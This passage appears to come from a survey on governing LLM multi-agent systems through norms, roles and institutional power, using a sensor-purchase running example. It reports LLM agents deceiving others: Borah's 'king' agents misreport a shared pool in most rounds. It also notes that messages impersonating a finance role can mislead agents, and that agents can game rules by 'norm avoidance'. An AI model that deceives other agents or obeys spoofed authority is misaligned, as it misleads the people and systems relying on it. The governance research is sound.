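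Their software works out these events from time-stamped records, such as messages and database entries, so it doesn't depend on an agent's own account of what it did. Chopra and Singh also proved that later records can't reverse an event. If the buyer orders on Wednesday and finance approves on Thursday, the violation stays on record, although the manufacturer may decide to overlook it.

Writing the rule out raises questions that are easy to miss in the original sentence. Under this wording, if a line stops on Wednesday, after the offer has arrived, approval is still required, though the manufacturer may well want to waive it. A buyer could also abuse the exception by waiting until a line stops to ask for offers, which would escape the rule without breaking it. Alcaraz, who uses rewards to train agents to comply with norms, calls this kind of gaming "norm avoidance".

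### A duty that begins with a breach

Boella and colleagues wanted agents to be able to break norms so that a system could express what should happen afterwards. For example, the manufacturer might require a buyer that orders without approval to report the breach to finance within a day. Logicians call this a contrary-to-duty obligation because it applies only if someone has violated another duty. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* explains the paradox such obligations raise using an example with the same structure, in which someone who breaks a promise should apologise.

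Let $k$ mean that the buyer gets approval before it orders, and $r$ that it reports a breach. Four statements describe the case:

$$O\,k \qquad\quad O(k \to \neg r) \qquad\quad \neg k \to O\,r \qquad\quad \neg k$$

The buyer ought to get approval. It ought to be that if the buyer gets approval, it doesn't report a breach. If it doesn't get approval, it ought to report one. It didn't get approval. In ordinary language, all four statements can be true together. But if $k$ means that the buyer gets approval and $r$ that it reports a breach, then in standard deontic logic $O\,k$ and $O(k \to \neg r)$ yield $O \neg r$, while $\neg k$ and $\neg k \to O\,r$ yield $O\,r$. The buyer must both report and not report, which contradicts the logic's principle that duties never conflict.

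The trouble arises because this logic defines something as obligatory if it is true in every acceptable world, meaning every possible course of events in which all duties are met. In all of those worlds, the buyer got approval and had nothing to report, so they can't be used to work out what a buyer that failed to get approval should do.

Two simple repairs don't work well. Dropping the ban on conflicting duties leaves the buyer with two opposite duties, and in logics of this family one such pair makes everything both obligatory and forbidden. Rewriting the reporting duty as $O(\neg k \to r)$ removes the contradiction, but this formula follows from $O\,k$ alone. So does the same formula with selling the factory in place of reporting, which would be read as a duty to sell the factory if the buyer lacks approval.

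Many logicians instead use a two-place operator, writing $O(r \mid \neg k)$ to mean that reporting is obligatory given that approval is missing. The logic in *A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) has such operators and also lets the condition refer to an agent's beliefs. A rule could then treat a buyer that knew it had no approval differently from one that had received a forged message.

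Singh's directed norms offer a more practical solution, because the violation of one norm can be the antecedent of another. When the buyer orders on Wednesday, it violates the prohibition, and this violation brings into force a duty to report by Thursday. No duty to stay silent arises, because a norm about approved orders would not come into force. Singh excludes norms that refer to themselves or to each other in a circle.

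### Checking each action as it happens

Joshi, Finin and colleagues (2026), in *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems*, apply these ideas to LLM agents. Their prototype, AgenticRei, sits between an agent and its tools and also covers messages between agents. Its rules are in Rei, an existing policy language with permissions, prohibitions, obligations and dispensations, which are waivers of an obligation. Each action goes through three steps:

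1. **Extract.** The software intercepts the tool call or message and reduces it to a subject, an action and a resource. It also discards any credential from an issuer that the policy doesn't trust.
2. **Evaluate.** A logic engine looks for rules that match. It returns a permission, a prohibition or a refusal by default, along with any duty attached to a permission. If the engine fails or runs out of time, the result is a refusal.
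3. **Apply.** The software lets the action run or blocks it and returns an explanation. The language model has no part in the decision.

In one example, an agent asks to install a program on a company computer. The engine determines that agents may do this, but that the permission carries a duty to notify the chief information security officer. The installation goes ahead, and the tool's reply to the model includes the text of the duty. A separate component records the duty with a deadline and raises an alert if the agent hasn't fulfilled it by then.

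Joshi and colleagues say the agent has permission to install only if it accepts the duty, but in their account it learns of the duty from the result of the installation, when it is too late to decline. A warning before the installation would suit agents better, since an agent that can't reach the security officer could then decide not to install anything.

The prototype guarantees that it records the duty, but not that the agent notifies anyone. Each decision took less than 10 milliseconds on one machine, which is fast enough for everyday use. Joshi and colleagues haven't reported testing whether LLM agents carry out such duties, and the prototype only simulates credential checks. They also leave open what should count as proof that an agent has carried out a duty, though they suggest a signed receipt from whoever the agent had to notify.

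Most access-control languages are designed to answer a narrower question, which is whether to allow an action. Joshi and colleagues compare Rei with three of them, XACML, Rego and Cedar, and with ODRL, a web standard for expressing rights over digital content:

| Language | A duty that follows from a permission | How it settles conflicts between rules |
|---|---|---|
| XACML | An instruction to the enforcing software, with no tracking afterwards | A method chosen for each set of policies |
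| Rego | No built-in form | The order in which the system loads the rules |
| Cedar | No built-in form | A prohibition always wins |
| ODRL | Has duties, but no means of enforcing or tracking them | No rules that rank other rules |
| Rei | Has duties, which AgenticRei tracks against a deadline | A named priority between two particular rules |

Chopra and Singh distinguish a norm, which binds an agent that may or may not comply, from an "obligation" in XACML, which the computer system carries out itself.

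A deontic language such as Rei adds little if the manufacturer only needs to enforce the spending threshold. Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that Rego and Cedar can also express basic permissions and prohibitions, so either could block an unapproved €6,000 order. Rei becomes useful when the manufacturer also wants to require a report after certain orders, waive that requirement for trusted suppliers, and keep a clear record of which rule took priority.

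### From written policy to formal rules

Writing such rules correctly is hard even for specialists. In another example from Joshi and colleagues, similar to the purchasing case, a payments agent needs treasury approval for high-value transactions. But the policy as printed contains only one permission, for payments with treasury approval, and refuses everything else, so it would block even the smallest routine payment without that approval. A human reader would guess the policy's intent, but a logic engine applies only what is written.

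Most organisations write their policies in prose, and a language model could produce a first draft of the formal version. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee, Silpasuwanchai and Anutariya, 2026) tested this on five policy documents from the Asian Institute of Technology, covering matters such as fees, housing and grievances. The system extracted 443 rules from 1,663 sentences across 81 pages.

Mistral 7B, a small open model, first labelled each sentence as an obligation, a permission, a prohibition or no rule at all. It then wrote a formula for each rule. "Students must register before classes begin", for example, became:

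$$\forall x\,(\text{Student}(x) \to O(\text{RegisterBefore}(x, \text{Classes})))$$

Fixed templates, not a model, turned the formula into an automatic check on the university's records. When the model couldn't produce a proper formula, the system translated the sentence directly into a check.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Correct type of rule | 86.9% of 443 rules |
| Well-formed formula | 79.2% (351 of 443) |
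| Final check with valid syntax | 90.5% (401 of 443) |
| Final check gives the right result on test records | F1 of 0.866, on 69 rules |

F1 combines false alarms and misses into one score, with a maximum of 1. The 86.9% is less impressive than it looks, because 308 of the rules were obligations and a program that labelled every rule an obligation would have scored 69.5%. The test of the final checks covered fewer than a sixth of the rules, and its reference answers came from the same project.

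The model had the most trouble with permissions, recognising 49 of 75 and labelling 22 of the others as obligations. Kaewsawee and colleagues attribute this to the word "may", which can express permission or possibility. They had to correct 12 labels in their own answer key for related reasons. In the purchasing case, mistaking a permission for an obligation would turn "finance may approve orders above €5,000" into a duty to approve every such order.

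The model's F1 for permissions fell to 0.038 on 200 clauses from lease contracts, because leases grant permission with phrases such as "Tenant shall be entitled to" and the model treated "shall" as a sign of obligation. A simple word-counting program, trained on labelled examples from the university's rules, did slightly better than the model on those rules and about as badly on the leases. Much of the model's apparent skill on the university's rules may therefore have come from matching words such as "must". Current models would probably misread fewer of the lease clauses.

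The model produced no proper formula for 92 rules, most of which were long, had several clauses or contained bulleted lists. Kaewsawee and colleagues checked them by hand and found none that needed a more powerful logic, so the difficulty was in parsing the sentences.

A translation can also be well formed but lose part of a rule. In one of the paper's illustrations, the rule that students must pay tuition fees before each semester becomes a check that the student has at least one payment on record, so a student who paid only once, and late, would pass. A builder who compared the check with the norm form would notice the error, because filling in the form requires working out what the deadline is and when each new instance begins.

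### Who decides what "reasonable" means

One of the university's rules allows the registrar to waive a course requirement in cases of "documented hardship". *PolicyKG* can record that the waiver overrides the requirement, and it found 12 such overrides in the documents. But the logic can't determine whether a particular student has documented hardship, so somebody has to read the student's papers and decide before the formal rule can be applied.

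The manufacturer would have the same problem if it told the buyer to accept only "reasonable" prices. It could instead set a limit, such as 10% above last year's price. Any program could check that, but the limit would be too low in a shortage, when every supplier charges 30% more and the factory still needs sensors. A language model could judge each offer in context, but it might judge two identical offers differently. Joshi and colleagues keep language models out of enforcement because of this inconsistency.

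The manufacturer could also leave the word "reasonable" vague and let the finance agent judge what is reasonable. The formal rule would then depend only on whether the finance agent had accepted the price. This keeps the rule short and leaves room for judgement, but it works only if the buyer can tell who holds the finance role and how far that agent's decisions bind everyone else.

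## Institutional roles: who has the authority to do what

When the buyer receives the message "The sensor order is approved," whether the order is actually approved depends on the sender's institutional role. The label "finance agent" suggests some authority over spending, but it doesn't distinguish between what the agent is able to do, what it is allowed to do, and which of its acts take effect.

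### Ability, permission and power

Artikis and Sergot's *Executable Specification of Open Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes ability, permission and institutional power. A finance agent is able to send an approval if its connection works, and is permitted to send it if no rule forbids it. An agent has institutional power if its role lets it change what others may or must do by performing an act that the institution recognises.

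The distinction draws on work by Jones and Sergot, who borrowed an example from the logician David Makinson. In the example, a church forbids its priests to marry a couple if only one of them belongs to the church, unless both promise to raise their children in its faith. A priest who performs the ceremony without that promise may face punishment, but the couple are still married. A priest too ill to perform any ceremony still has the power to marry people and lacks only the ability.

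The purchasing case works in the same way. Suppose the manufacturer tells the finance agent not to approve anything in the last week of a quarter:

| Act | Able | Permitted | Empowered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The finance agent approves the order in a normal week | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approved |
| The finance agent approves it in the last week | Yes | No | Yes | Approved, but the finance agent has broken a rule |
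| The finance agent tries to approve it while offline | No | Yes | Yes | Not approved |
| The buyer recommends the order to finance | Yes | Yes | No | Not approved, and nobody is at fault |
| The buyer announces that the order is approved | Yes | No | No | Not approved, and the buyer has broken a rule |

The approval in the second row counts as valid because the buyer can't see the finance agent's private instructions, and could never rely on an approval if those instructions could undo it. The manufacturer therefore has to accept a purchase it had tried to prevent, though it can still penalise the finance agent.

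The same distinction resolves the earlier conflict in which the finance agent's file capped its approvals at €5,500. If the cap limits only its permission, its approval of the €6,000 order is valid and the finance agent is at fault. If the cap limits its power, the order is not approved, and a buyer that relied on the message has unknowingly broken the €5,000 rule. Everyone who has to rely on a power should therefore be able to see its limits, while limits on permission can stay private.

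Most software can't express the second row. *Allowed, or enabled, that is the question* points out that computer systems generally treat a lack of permission as a lack of power. A tool built that way would reject the finance agent's approval in the last week of the quarter, even if the manufacturer would rather let such approvals stand and deal with them afterwards.

Artikis and Sergot separate permission from institutional power in a working program for NetBill, a protocol for buying digital goods. In one version of its rules, a merchant may send a consumer at most ten unsolicited quotes, but the consumer can still accept an eleventh and form a contract. In a stricter version, a quote has effect only if the consumer asked for it. The merchant may still send unsolicited quotes as advertising, but the consumer cannot accept them.

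In a sample run, an agent accepts a quote of 23 for a book, although the rules forbid it to accept a price it can't afford. The contract is still valid, so the agent owes 23. It pays only 13 by the deadline and loses its role as a consumer. If it had been allowed to accept the quote and then failed to pay, it would have been suspended temporarily.

### How a message becomes an approval

The finance agent's message counts as an approval only because a rule gives it that status. The philosopher John Searle describes such rules with the formula "X counts as Y in context C". Searle (2007), in *What Is an Institution?*, defines an institution as a collectively accepted system of rules that lets people create institutional facts, such as a piece of paper being money. The paper's physical structure alone doesn't let anyone buy things with it. In the sensor purchase, X is the finance agent's message,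 Y is an approval, and C is the manufacturer's purchasing rules.

Herzig, Lorini and Troquard, in *A dynamic logic of institutional actions*, distinguish counting as something from causing it. Firing a gun can cause a death whatever anybody has agreed, but checkmate wins a game only because the rules of chess make it a win. They attach each counts-as rule to a role:

$$\alpha_1 \ \overset{r}{\rightsquigarrow}\ \alpha_2$$

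This means that doing $\alpha_1$ while holding role $r$ counts as doing $\alpha_2$. If $m$ is the act of sending the approval message and $a$ is the act of making the order an approved one, agent $i$ can approve the order by sending the message when three conditions hold:

$$A_i(m) \;\wedge\; R_i(\text{finance}) \;\wedge\; \left(m \ \overset{\text{finance}}{\rightsquigarrow}\ a\right)$$

The first condition is that $i$ can send the message, the second that $i$ holds the finance role, and the third that the manufacturer has the relevant rule. The buyer can send the same message, and the rule exists, but the buyer doesn't hold the finance role, so its message doesn't approve anything. The message may have other effects, such as misleading the supplier.

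For LLM agents, the second condition is the easiest to get wrong. A sender can begin a message to the buyer's model with "This is finance" without holding that role. Models may also defer to an impressive title, which is a problem of unequal relationships. It is safer for ordinary software to identify the account that sent the message and look up its role in a record that the agents can't edit.

A full counts-as rule must specify more than a role and a message. COHUBICOL, a research project on law and computing, lists the conditions for validly exercising a legal power. They cover who acts and in what position, the required circumstances, anything that would undo the act, the procedure, the act itself, and the people it affects. For the sensor order, the finance agent might have to reply through the approvals channel and name the order and the price. The approval might fail if the buyer had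 misreported the offer. Working through the list also exposes questions the rule leaves open, such as whether approval at €6,000 still covers the order if the supplier adds €200 for delivery.

Such rules usually have exceptions. In an example from Governatori and Rotolo, in *A Computational Framework for Institutional Agency*, raising a hand at an auction counts as a bid, but perhaps not if the person is also scratching their head. They use defeasible logic, in which one rule can defeat another:

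```
r1:  finance sends "approved"               =>  the order is approved
r2:  the price has risen since the message  =>  the order is not approved
r2 beats r1
```

The program can conclude that the order is approved only if the conditions of some rule for that conclusion hold. Every rule for the opposite conclusion must also either have a condition that fails or lose to a stronger rule that applies. If the price has risen to €6,200, r2 applies and no stronger rule overrides it, so the program can no longer conclude that the order is approved. The time to work out all the conclusions grows in proportion to the size of the rule set, so a tool could run this check before every order.

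Grossi, Meyer and Dignum (2008) identify three readings of "counts as" in *The many faces of counts-as*. The weakest only classifies things within a context, as when a company treats emails as written records. The strongest is a constitutive rule, which creates the status it describes. The approval rule is constitutive because without it the manufacturer would have messages from finance but no approvals.

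Some philosophers doubt that constitutive rules add anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* reports that Francesco Guala, following Frank Hindriks, treats them as naming devices. On this view, "approved" is a short name for a set of ordinary rules, such as that the buyer may order and that accounts must pay the invoice. This is plausible, since a programmer could write those rules without the word, but the word reduces the number of rules needed. If there are three ways to obtain approval and four things that follow from it, a system needs twelve rules without the intermediate status and seven with it. With the status, the manufacturer also has to add only one rule when it appoints a second approver.

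### A purchasing team in MOISE+

A counts-as rule refers to roles, so something else has to define them and relate them to each other. MOISE+, an organisational model for multi-agent systems, does this in three parts, which Soulé, Jamont and colleagues (2025) summarise in *An Organizationally-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Explainability and Control in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The structural part contains roles, groups and the links between roles. The functional part breaks goals into plans and bundles them into missions. The deontic part connects the other two by stating which roles must or may take on which missions, and when.

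The manufacturer's team could look like this:

```
STRUCTURAL
  roles:          employee; buyer, approver and treasurer inherit from it
  group:          purchasing team, with 1 buyer, 1 approver, 1 treasurer
  authority:      approver over buyer; treasurer over approver
  communication:  buyer with approver; buyer with the supplier's seller
  compatibility:  one agent may be both approver and treasurer;
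                  the buyer may hold neither of these roles

FUNCTIONAL
  goal:           the factory has 40 sensors
  plan:           in sequence, get an offer, decide on it, place the order
  missions:       BUY   = get an offer and place the order  (1 agent)
                  CHECK = decide on the offer               (1 agent)

DEONTIC
  buyer:          must take on BUY, at any time
  approver:       must take on CHECK, on working days
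  treasurer:      may take on CHECK, at any time
```

The finance agent fills the approver role. A program can now check most of what the buyer's persona left out about authority. The compatibility entry stops one agent from both requesting and approving a purchase, a safeguard companies also use with human staff. This safeguard is weaker for LLM agents than it looks, because the same misleading offer may fool both a buyer and an approver that run on the same model.

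An authority link doesn't specify which message completes a decision, or whether that decision is valid if the approver breaks an instruction. The deontic part contains obligations and permissions but no powers, so the manufacturer still needs its counts-as rule. The authority link also needs a scope. It presumably lets the approver reject an offer, but the entry doesn't specify whether the approver could tell the buyer to use a different supplier.

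Soulé and colleagues used MOISE+ to guide agents that learn by trial and error, rather than LLM agents. Each role has a set of expected actions and a "constraint hardness" between 0 and 1. At every step the software draws a random number. If the number is below the hardness, the agent must choose one of the role's actions. Otherwise it may choose any action. With a hardness of 1, the agent can never depart from its role. The designer can instead leave every action available and reduce the agent's reward when it departs from its role.

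Soulé and colleagues found that agents in four test environments behaved as their roles prescribed, and a separate analysis of the agents' behaviour recovered roles close to those assigned. But the researchers carried over only roles, missions, obligations and permissions, because they regarded links and compatibilities as already part of the roles. Their results therefore don't show whether agents respect an authority link.

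### Electronic institutions

Once the roles are recorded, software can use them to decide which messages to admit. An electronic institution works this way. Researchers in Barcelona developed ISLANDER, an editor for specifying an institution's roles and the order of interactions, and AMELI, which runs the resulting institution.

García-Camino, Rodríguez-Aguilar and colleagues, in *A Distributed Architecture for Norm-Aware Agent Societies*, explain how it works. The designer divides the interaction into scenes, each with its own protocol. Every message includes the sender's role and the recipient's role as well as their names. In their example, agent 4 offers to sell agent 3 a car:

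```
inform(ag4, seller, ag3, buyer, offer(car, 1200), 10)
```

The last number is the time. Each outside agent takes part in the institution only through a governor agent, a program that follows the protocol on its behalf. The outside agent decides what to offer or whether to accept, and the governor makes sure that the agent's role permits the message at that point.

The sensor purchase might have three scenes:

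| Scene | Stage | Message admitted | Sender's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | After a request for a price | Offer | Seller |
| Approval | At the start | Request for approval | Buyer |
| Approval | After the request | Approve or refuse | Approver |
| Ordering | After approval | Order | Buyer |

If the buyer tries to send "approve" in the second scene, the system records the attempt but doesn't confirm it as a legal message. The order stays unapproved even if every model involved treats the buyer's message as a valid approval.

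García-Camino and colleagues add norms on top of the protocol. For example, an auction may let bidders leave at any time, but it would be improper to leave without paying. When agent 3 agrees to buy the car, a rule adds an obligation to pay 1,200 and a prohibition on asking to leave the payment scene. The institution can then discard an improper message, impose a penalty, or do both.

Admission rules check who sends a message and when, but not whether the decision behind it is sound. A finance agent that believes a false story about an emergency can still send a valid approval. LLM agents also tend to write in ordinary sentences, and a reply such as "sure, go ahead" isn't one of the messages in the table. A builder can accommodate informal messages by letting agents converse freely and making only a few acts formal. The finance agent could discuss the sensors with the buyer, but only its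 call to an approval tool would change the order's status. Governance graphs, covered under monitoring and sanctions, apply a related idea to LLM agents.

### Roles in today's agent frameworks

Most LLM agents work without any of these mechanisms. *Agentifying Agentic AI*, a position paper by Dignum and Dignum (November 2025), compares current systems with ten concepts from older research on multi-agent systems. It marks norms, institutions and roles as "not modeled", and describes communication between agents as ad hoc and in natural language. Dignum and Dignum argue that builders expect models to learn social structure from training data, which makes consistent behaviour and shared responsibility hard to ensure.

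Dignum and Dignum's table gives verdicts without surveying products, but its verdict on roles fits CrewAI, which has no field for what an agent may approve. It is less accurate for recent prototypes such as AgenticRei, which enforces norms outside the model. They suggest starting with a traditional agent and using language models for particular parts of its work. When an agent requests approval, for example, a model could assess whether €6,000 is a fair price, while ordinary code checks whether the agent answering the request holds the approver role.

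The TaskWeave system falls between a role prompt and a full institution. *Can LLM Agents Sustain Long-Horizon Organizational Dynamics?* (Zhu, Yue et al., 2026) uses it to simulate a year at a software company with 15 agents in three tiers (a boss, managers and workers) and three departments. Each agent has personal attributes, such as its background, and a separate description of its function. A delegation graph connects agents that may pass work to each other. When an agent delegates a task, the software considers only agents in the target tier that the graph connects to the delegating agent, and picks the one whose role best matches the task.

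The graph contains information that the prompts lack. The sample prompt for the chief product officer includes a name, an address, a phone number, a degree from Stanford, and constraints such as "Balance innovation with regulatory compliance". It doesn't mention a budget or any decision the officer can make alone.

To measure whether plans led to finished work, an evaluating model turned each monthly or weekly plan into a checklist. Zhu and colleagues counted the items completed in the planned period, and then those completed either on time or later:

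| Model running the agents | Monthly, on time | Monthly, including late | Weekly, on time | Weekly, including late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 81.9% | 92.7% | 87.3% | 98.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.7% | 91.4% | 71.4% | 95.3% |
| DeepSeek-v3 | 75.2% | 82.0% | 78.9% | 92.6% |
| Moonshot-v1-8K | 71.0% | 83.8% | 72.6% | 91.7% |
| GLM-4-Flash | – | – | 57.8% | 68.2% |

The dashes mark plans that were too poorly structured to evaluate. Llama-3.1-70B produced no usable plans for either period. All six models are much less capable than current ones, so the absolute figures probably understate what such a simulation could do now.

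Different models also divided the work differently within the same structure. An expert had set a target share of the work for each of 11 worker roles, such as 15% for the product manager and 5% for the quality engineer. Gemini and DeepSeek spread tasks over more of the roles and came closer to these targets. GLM gave too much work to a few roles and neglected others, which shows that a role can exist in the graph and still do very little.

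The completion rates depend on the agents' written records, since the evaluating models judged progress from summaries and output files. When Zhu and colleagues withheld important parts of that documentation, the measured rate fell by about 50 percentage points. They chose not to remove components one at a time because they considered the parts too closely connected. The study therefore can't separate the contribution of the roles from that of the planning cycle or the shared memory.

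The study also did not test authority. The software restricted delegation to the graph, so the study gives no evidence on whether agents would have respected those limits by themselves. A worker announcing a new company strategy would have been a more direct test. The simulation shows that a builder can maintain a role structure cheaply over a long run, since the full year with GPT-4o-mini cost $17.84.

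### When fixed roles don't fit the work

Open-ended work rarely stays within assigned roles. A production line may stop while the approver is off duty, or a tester may find a fault that it could repair faster than it could report. Artikis and Sergot note that making every violation impossible makes a system rigid and may discourage agents from joining.

Dignum and Dignum similarly object to treating social structures only as constraints. People accept that a man may break the speed limit when his partner is about to give birth. Roles also have imprecise limits. A boss can ask a secretary to bring coffee to a meeting, but not to deliver it to the boss's home. No list of permitted acts covers every such case, and they doubt that models can learn the exceptions from data, because violations are rare and varied. They don't test this, and current models would probably handle the coffee example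 easily.

The objection is more convincing against roles that prescribe tasks than against roles that grant powers. The manufacturer could let any agent look for cheaper sensors while allowing only one role to approve spending. Fixed roles also leave some room for adaptation. When Zhu and colleagues introduced external events into their simulated company, new policies led to more compliance work and economic shocks led to more cost control. But these events changed the mix of familiar work without requiring a role that the company lacked.

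Delegation can allow someone else to approve a purchase when the usual approver is absent. Governatori and Rotolo describe rules under which a contract that one person makes in another's name has the same effect as if the other person had made it. The manufacturer could likewise provide that a deputy's approval counts as the finance agent's own. The rule would need a spending limit, an end date and a statement of whether the deputy can appoint another deputy. Delegating a task does not by itself delegate the power to approve. If the finance agent writes "use your judgement on this one", the buyer may take on the task of assessing the price, but it can approve the purchase only if a rule gives the message that effect. In the MOISE+ team, role compatibility would rule out giving the buyer that power.

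Agents can also change roles. In NetBill, an agent applying to become a consumer must have a balance of at least 1,000. A role-assigning authority can then admit it, as long as there are no more than two consumers for every merchant. A merchant can resign only when it has no open quotes or outstanding deliveries, so it can't escape its obligations by leaving. A suspended consumer keeps its unmet obligations, but an expelled one loses the obligations attached to the role, which could benefit a debtor. Commitments attached to a role therefore need their own rules for what happens when the holder changes.

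Sometimes rules have to change, for instance when inflation makes €5,000 too low a threshold. Herzig and colleagues' logic lets agents gain and lose roles but keeps its counts-as rules fixed, a limitation they acknowledge. Artikis and Sergot also fix their rules before the system starts, and treat changes during operation as work in progress. Legislatures offer a model, since they pass new laws under procedures set by existing law. The manufacturer could adopt a rule that a signed notice from its human finance director counts as a change to the threshold from the following day. Purchases already under way would keep the old threshold, so nobody could make an order valid by raising the threshold after placing it. Agents should not be able to issue these notices, because a buyer that could raise its own threshold would not be limited by it.

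## Unequal relationships between agents

The buyer can use a role record to find out who can approve its order, but the record doesn't cover the supplier, which has no position in the manufacturer's organisation. Neither company has authority over the other, but one may be able to wait a month for a deal while the other has only a few days. A relationship model records differences like this so that an agent can consider them when deciding how hard to bargain, whose statements to rely on, and when to concede.

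### Six kinds of asymmetry

Two agents can be unequal in at least six ways, and the agent that is ahead in one may be behind in another:

| Kind | What it concerns | In the sensor purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Formal authority | Whose decisions bind the other | Finance can refuse the buyer's order, but the supplier can't order the buyer to do anything |
| Control of resources | Who holds what the other needs | The supplier has the sensors and the manufacturer has the money |
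| Information | Who knows something the other doesn't | The supplier knows what a sensor costs to make, and the buyer knows how many the factory has left |
| Order of action | Who chooses after seeing the other's choice | The supplier names a price, then the buyer accepts it or doesn't |
| Dependence | Who loses more if the dealings end | This varies with the factory's stock and the number of other sellers |
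| Status | Who gets more respect | The supplier is a famous firm |

*Status Hierarchies in Language Models* (Barkett, 2026) follows earlier sociologists in defining status as a position in a hierarchy that comes from accumulated esteem, honour and respect. Status often accompanies authority but does not by itself confer it. For example, a famous supplier has no more right to command a buyer than an obscure one does.

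Dependence is the easiest of the six to quantify. Suppose another seller could deliver the sensors in time for €6,900. Losing the €6,000 deal would then cost the manufacturer €900. If the supplier expects a profit of €1,500 from the sale and has no other customer, it needs the deal more than the manufacturer does. But if the other seller takes three weeks to deliver and the factory has stock for only one, the manufacturer would also lose two weeks of production, and it would probably need the deal more than the supplier does.

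A relationship model stores these as facts about an ordered pair of agents, with each entry describing the first agent in relation to the second:

```
relation(buyer, supplier), as of Tuesday
  authority:    none
  resources:    holds the €6,000; lacks the sensors
  information:  knows the factory's stock, not the supplier's costs
  order:        chooses after seeing the offer
  dependence:   would lose €900 without the deal
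  status:       lower
```

A program can infer some entries for the reverse pair from this record. For example, if the buyer chooses second, the supplier chooses first. Dependence needs a separate entry in each direction, because two companies can both depend heavily on each other, or hardly at all. The entries also need dates, since a delivery or a breakdown can suddenly change them.

The two companies can't simply share one such record. Both need to know who has authority to sign for the manufacturer, but the supplier might raise its price if it knew the manufacturer had only a week's stock left. Each company therefore has to estimate how much the other depends on it, and its agent should treat that entry in its record as a guess.

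### Hohfeld's pairs

Early in the twentieth century the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld sorted legal relations into pairs of positions. Singh (2025), in *Norms and Organizations*, applies them to software agents:

| One party has | The other has | Meaning | Between buyer and supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim | A duty | One can require something of the other | The supplier has a claim to an answer by Friday, and the buyer has a duty to give one |
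| A privilege | An exposure | One is free to act because the other has no claim against it | The buyer may ask other sellers for prices, and the supplier has no ground for complaint |
| A power | A liability | One can change the other's claims and duties | By accepting the offer, the buyer puts the supplier under a duty to deliver |
| An immunity | A disability | One is beyond the reach of the other's power | Once the buyer has accepted, the supplier can't change the price |

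Each row describes one fact from two sides, so a program needs to store only one term of each pair. The choice between rows matters more, because the supplier's promise to hold its price until Friday could give the buyer either a claim or an immunity. If it gives only a claim, the supplier can still raise the price to €6,200 on Wednesday, and the buyer can only complain that the promise was broken. If it gives an immunity, the increase has no effect and the buyer can still accept at €6,000. Two agents that have both recorded "price held until Friday" may not discover until Wednesday that they meant different things.

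Of the five types of norm described earlier, only authorizations and powers burden the object rather than the subject, because they give the subject an option that it doesn't have to use. Singh calls all these burdens liabilities, a wider use of the word than Hohfeld's, and for powers the two uses can apply to different parties. When the manufacturer gives the finance agent its institutional power to approve orders, the manufacturer has the liability in Singh's sense, because it must pay for whatever finance approves. The buyer has the liability in Hohfeld's sense, because finance's decisions change the buyer's freedom to order.

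Hohfeld's positions don't measure how much one agent depends on another. The buyer has the same legal freedom to go elsewhere whether five other sellers have sensors or none do. An agent can work out what it may do from the legal positions, but it also needs facts about stock, timing and alternatives to judge how useful that freedom is.

### A shared pool with a boss or a king

Experiments can create inequality by changing what agents are able to do. Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, did this with a game for four agents, all running on the same language model. In each of up to 12 rounds, they draw money from a common pool that starts at $120. They draw in multiples of $3, normally up to $30 each. If $R_t$ is what they leave in round $t$, the next round starts with

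$$P_{t+1} = \begin{cases} \min(120,\ 2R_t) & \text{if } R_t \ge 12 \\ 0 & \text{if } R_t < 12 \end{cases}$$

The remainder, $R_t$, doubles, up to the original $120, unless it is under $12, in which case the pool is permanently lost. An agent that draws $z$ dollars earns $z/3 + R_t/4$ for the round. Drawing $3 therefore earns it $1 but takes 75 cents from each of the four agents, including itself. The agent gains 25 cents overall, while the group loses $2.

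In a typical round of GPT-4o's games, three agents draw $12 each from a pool of $120, leaving $84. The fourth then draws $15, leaving $69. Doubling that would give $138, which exceeds the pool's maximum, so the next round starts with $120. The first three agents earn $21.25 each and the fourth earns $22.25. If the three had drawn $15 each and the fourth $60, only $15 would have remained, and the next round would have started with $30.

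The game has four versions, three of them adapted from an experiment that James Cox, Elinor Ostrom and James Walker ran with people in 2011. In the equal version, everyone draws at the same time. In the boss version, three workers draw first, then the boss sees what they took and draws under the same $30 limit. In the king version, the king also draws last but may take everything that is left. In the fourth version, which Borah added, the king also announces the size of the pool before the other three draw, and the announcement may be false.

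Borah ran each version five times per model. These are the shares of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds, for the six models that the paper analyses most closely:

| Model | Equal agents | Boss | King | King that announces the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
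| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Across all eleven models, the survival rate fell by an average of 34.5% with a boss, 72.7% with a king and 87.3% with a king that announced the pool. For the six models in the table, it fell by 53.3% with a boss. The harm from order of action alone therefore varies a lot between models, while an unlimited right to draw was destructive for most.

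The effect of the limit is clearest with GPT-5. Its boss drew about $30 in every round, the most it could, while its workers drew about $9 each. The total of about $57 was just under the $60 that a full pool can replace, so the pool survived even though one agent took more than three times as much as any other. Without the limit, GPT-5's pool lasted 3.8 rounds on average. Across the six models, the pool lasted longer with a boss than with a king in 22 of 30 matched pairs of runs, and for a shorter time in only one.

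False announcements were common but did less additional damage. The kings misreported the pool in 108 of 115 rounds, usually understating it so that the others would take less. GPT-4o, the most cooperative of the six models overall, did so in all 40 of its rounds. But a king that could already take everything had little to gain by lying. Payoffs became more unequal, but the further drop in the pool's lifetime could be due to chance (p = 0.34).

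Borah made the agents unequal through their rights and the order in which they acted, and checked whether the words "king" and "peasant" were causing the results. With neutral labels such as "Agent D" instead, GPT-4o-mini's pool still collapsed in about one round and GPT-4o's still lasted all 12. The check covered only one version of the game and two models, though these were the models with the most extreme results.

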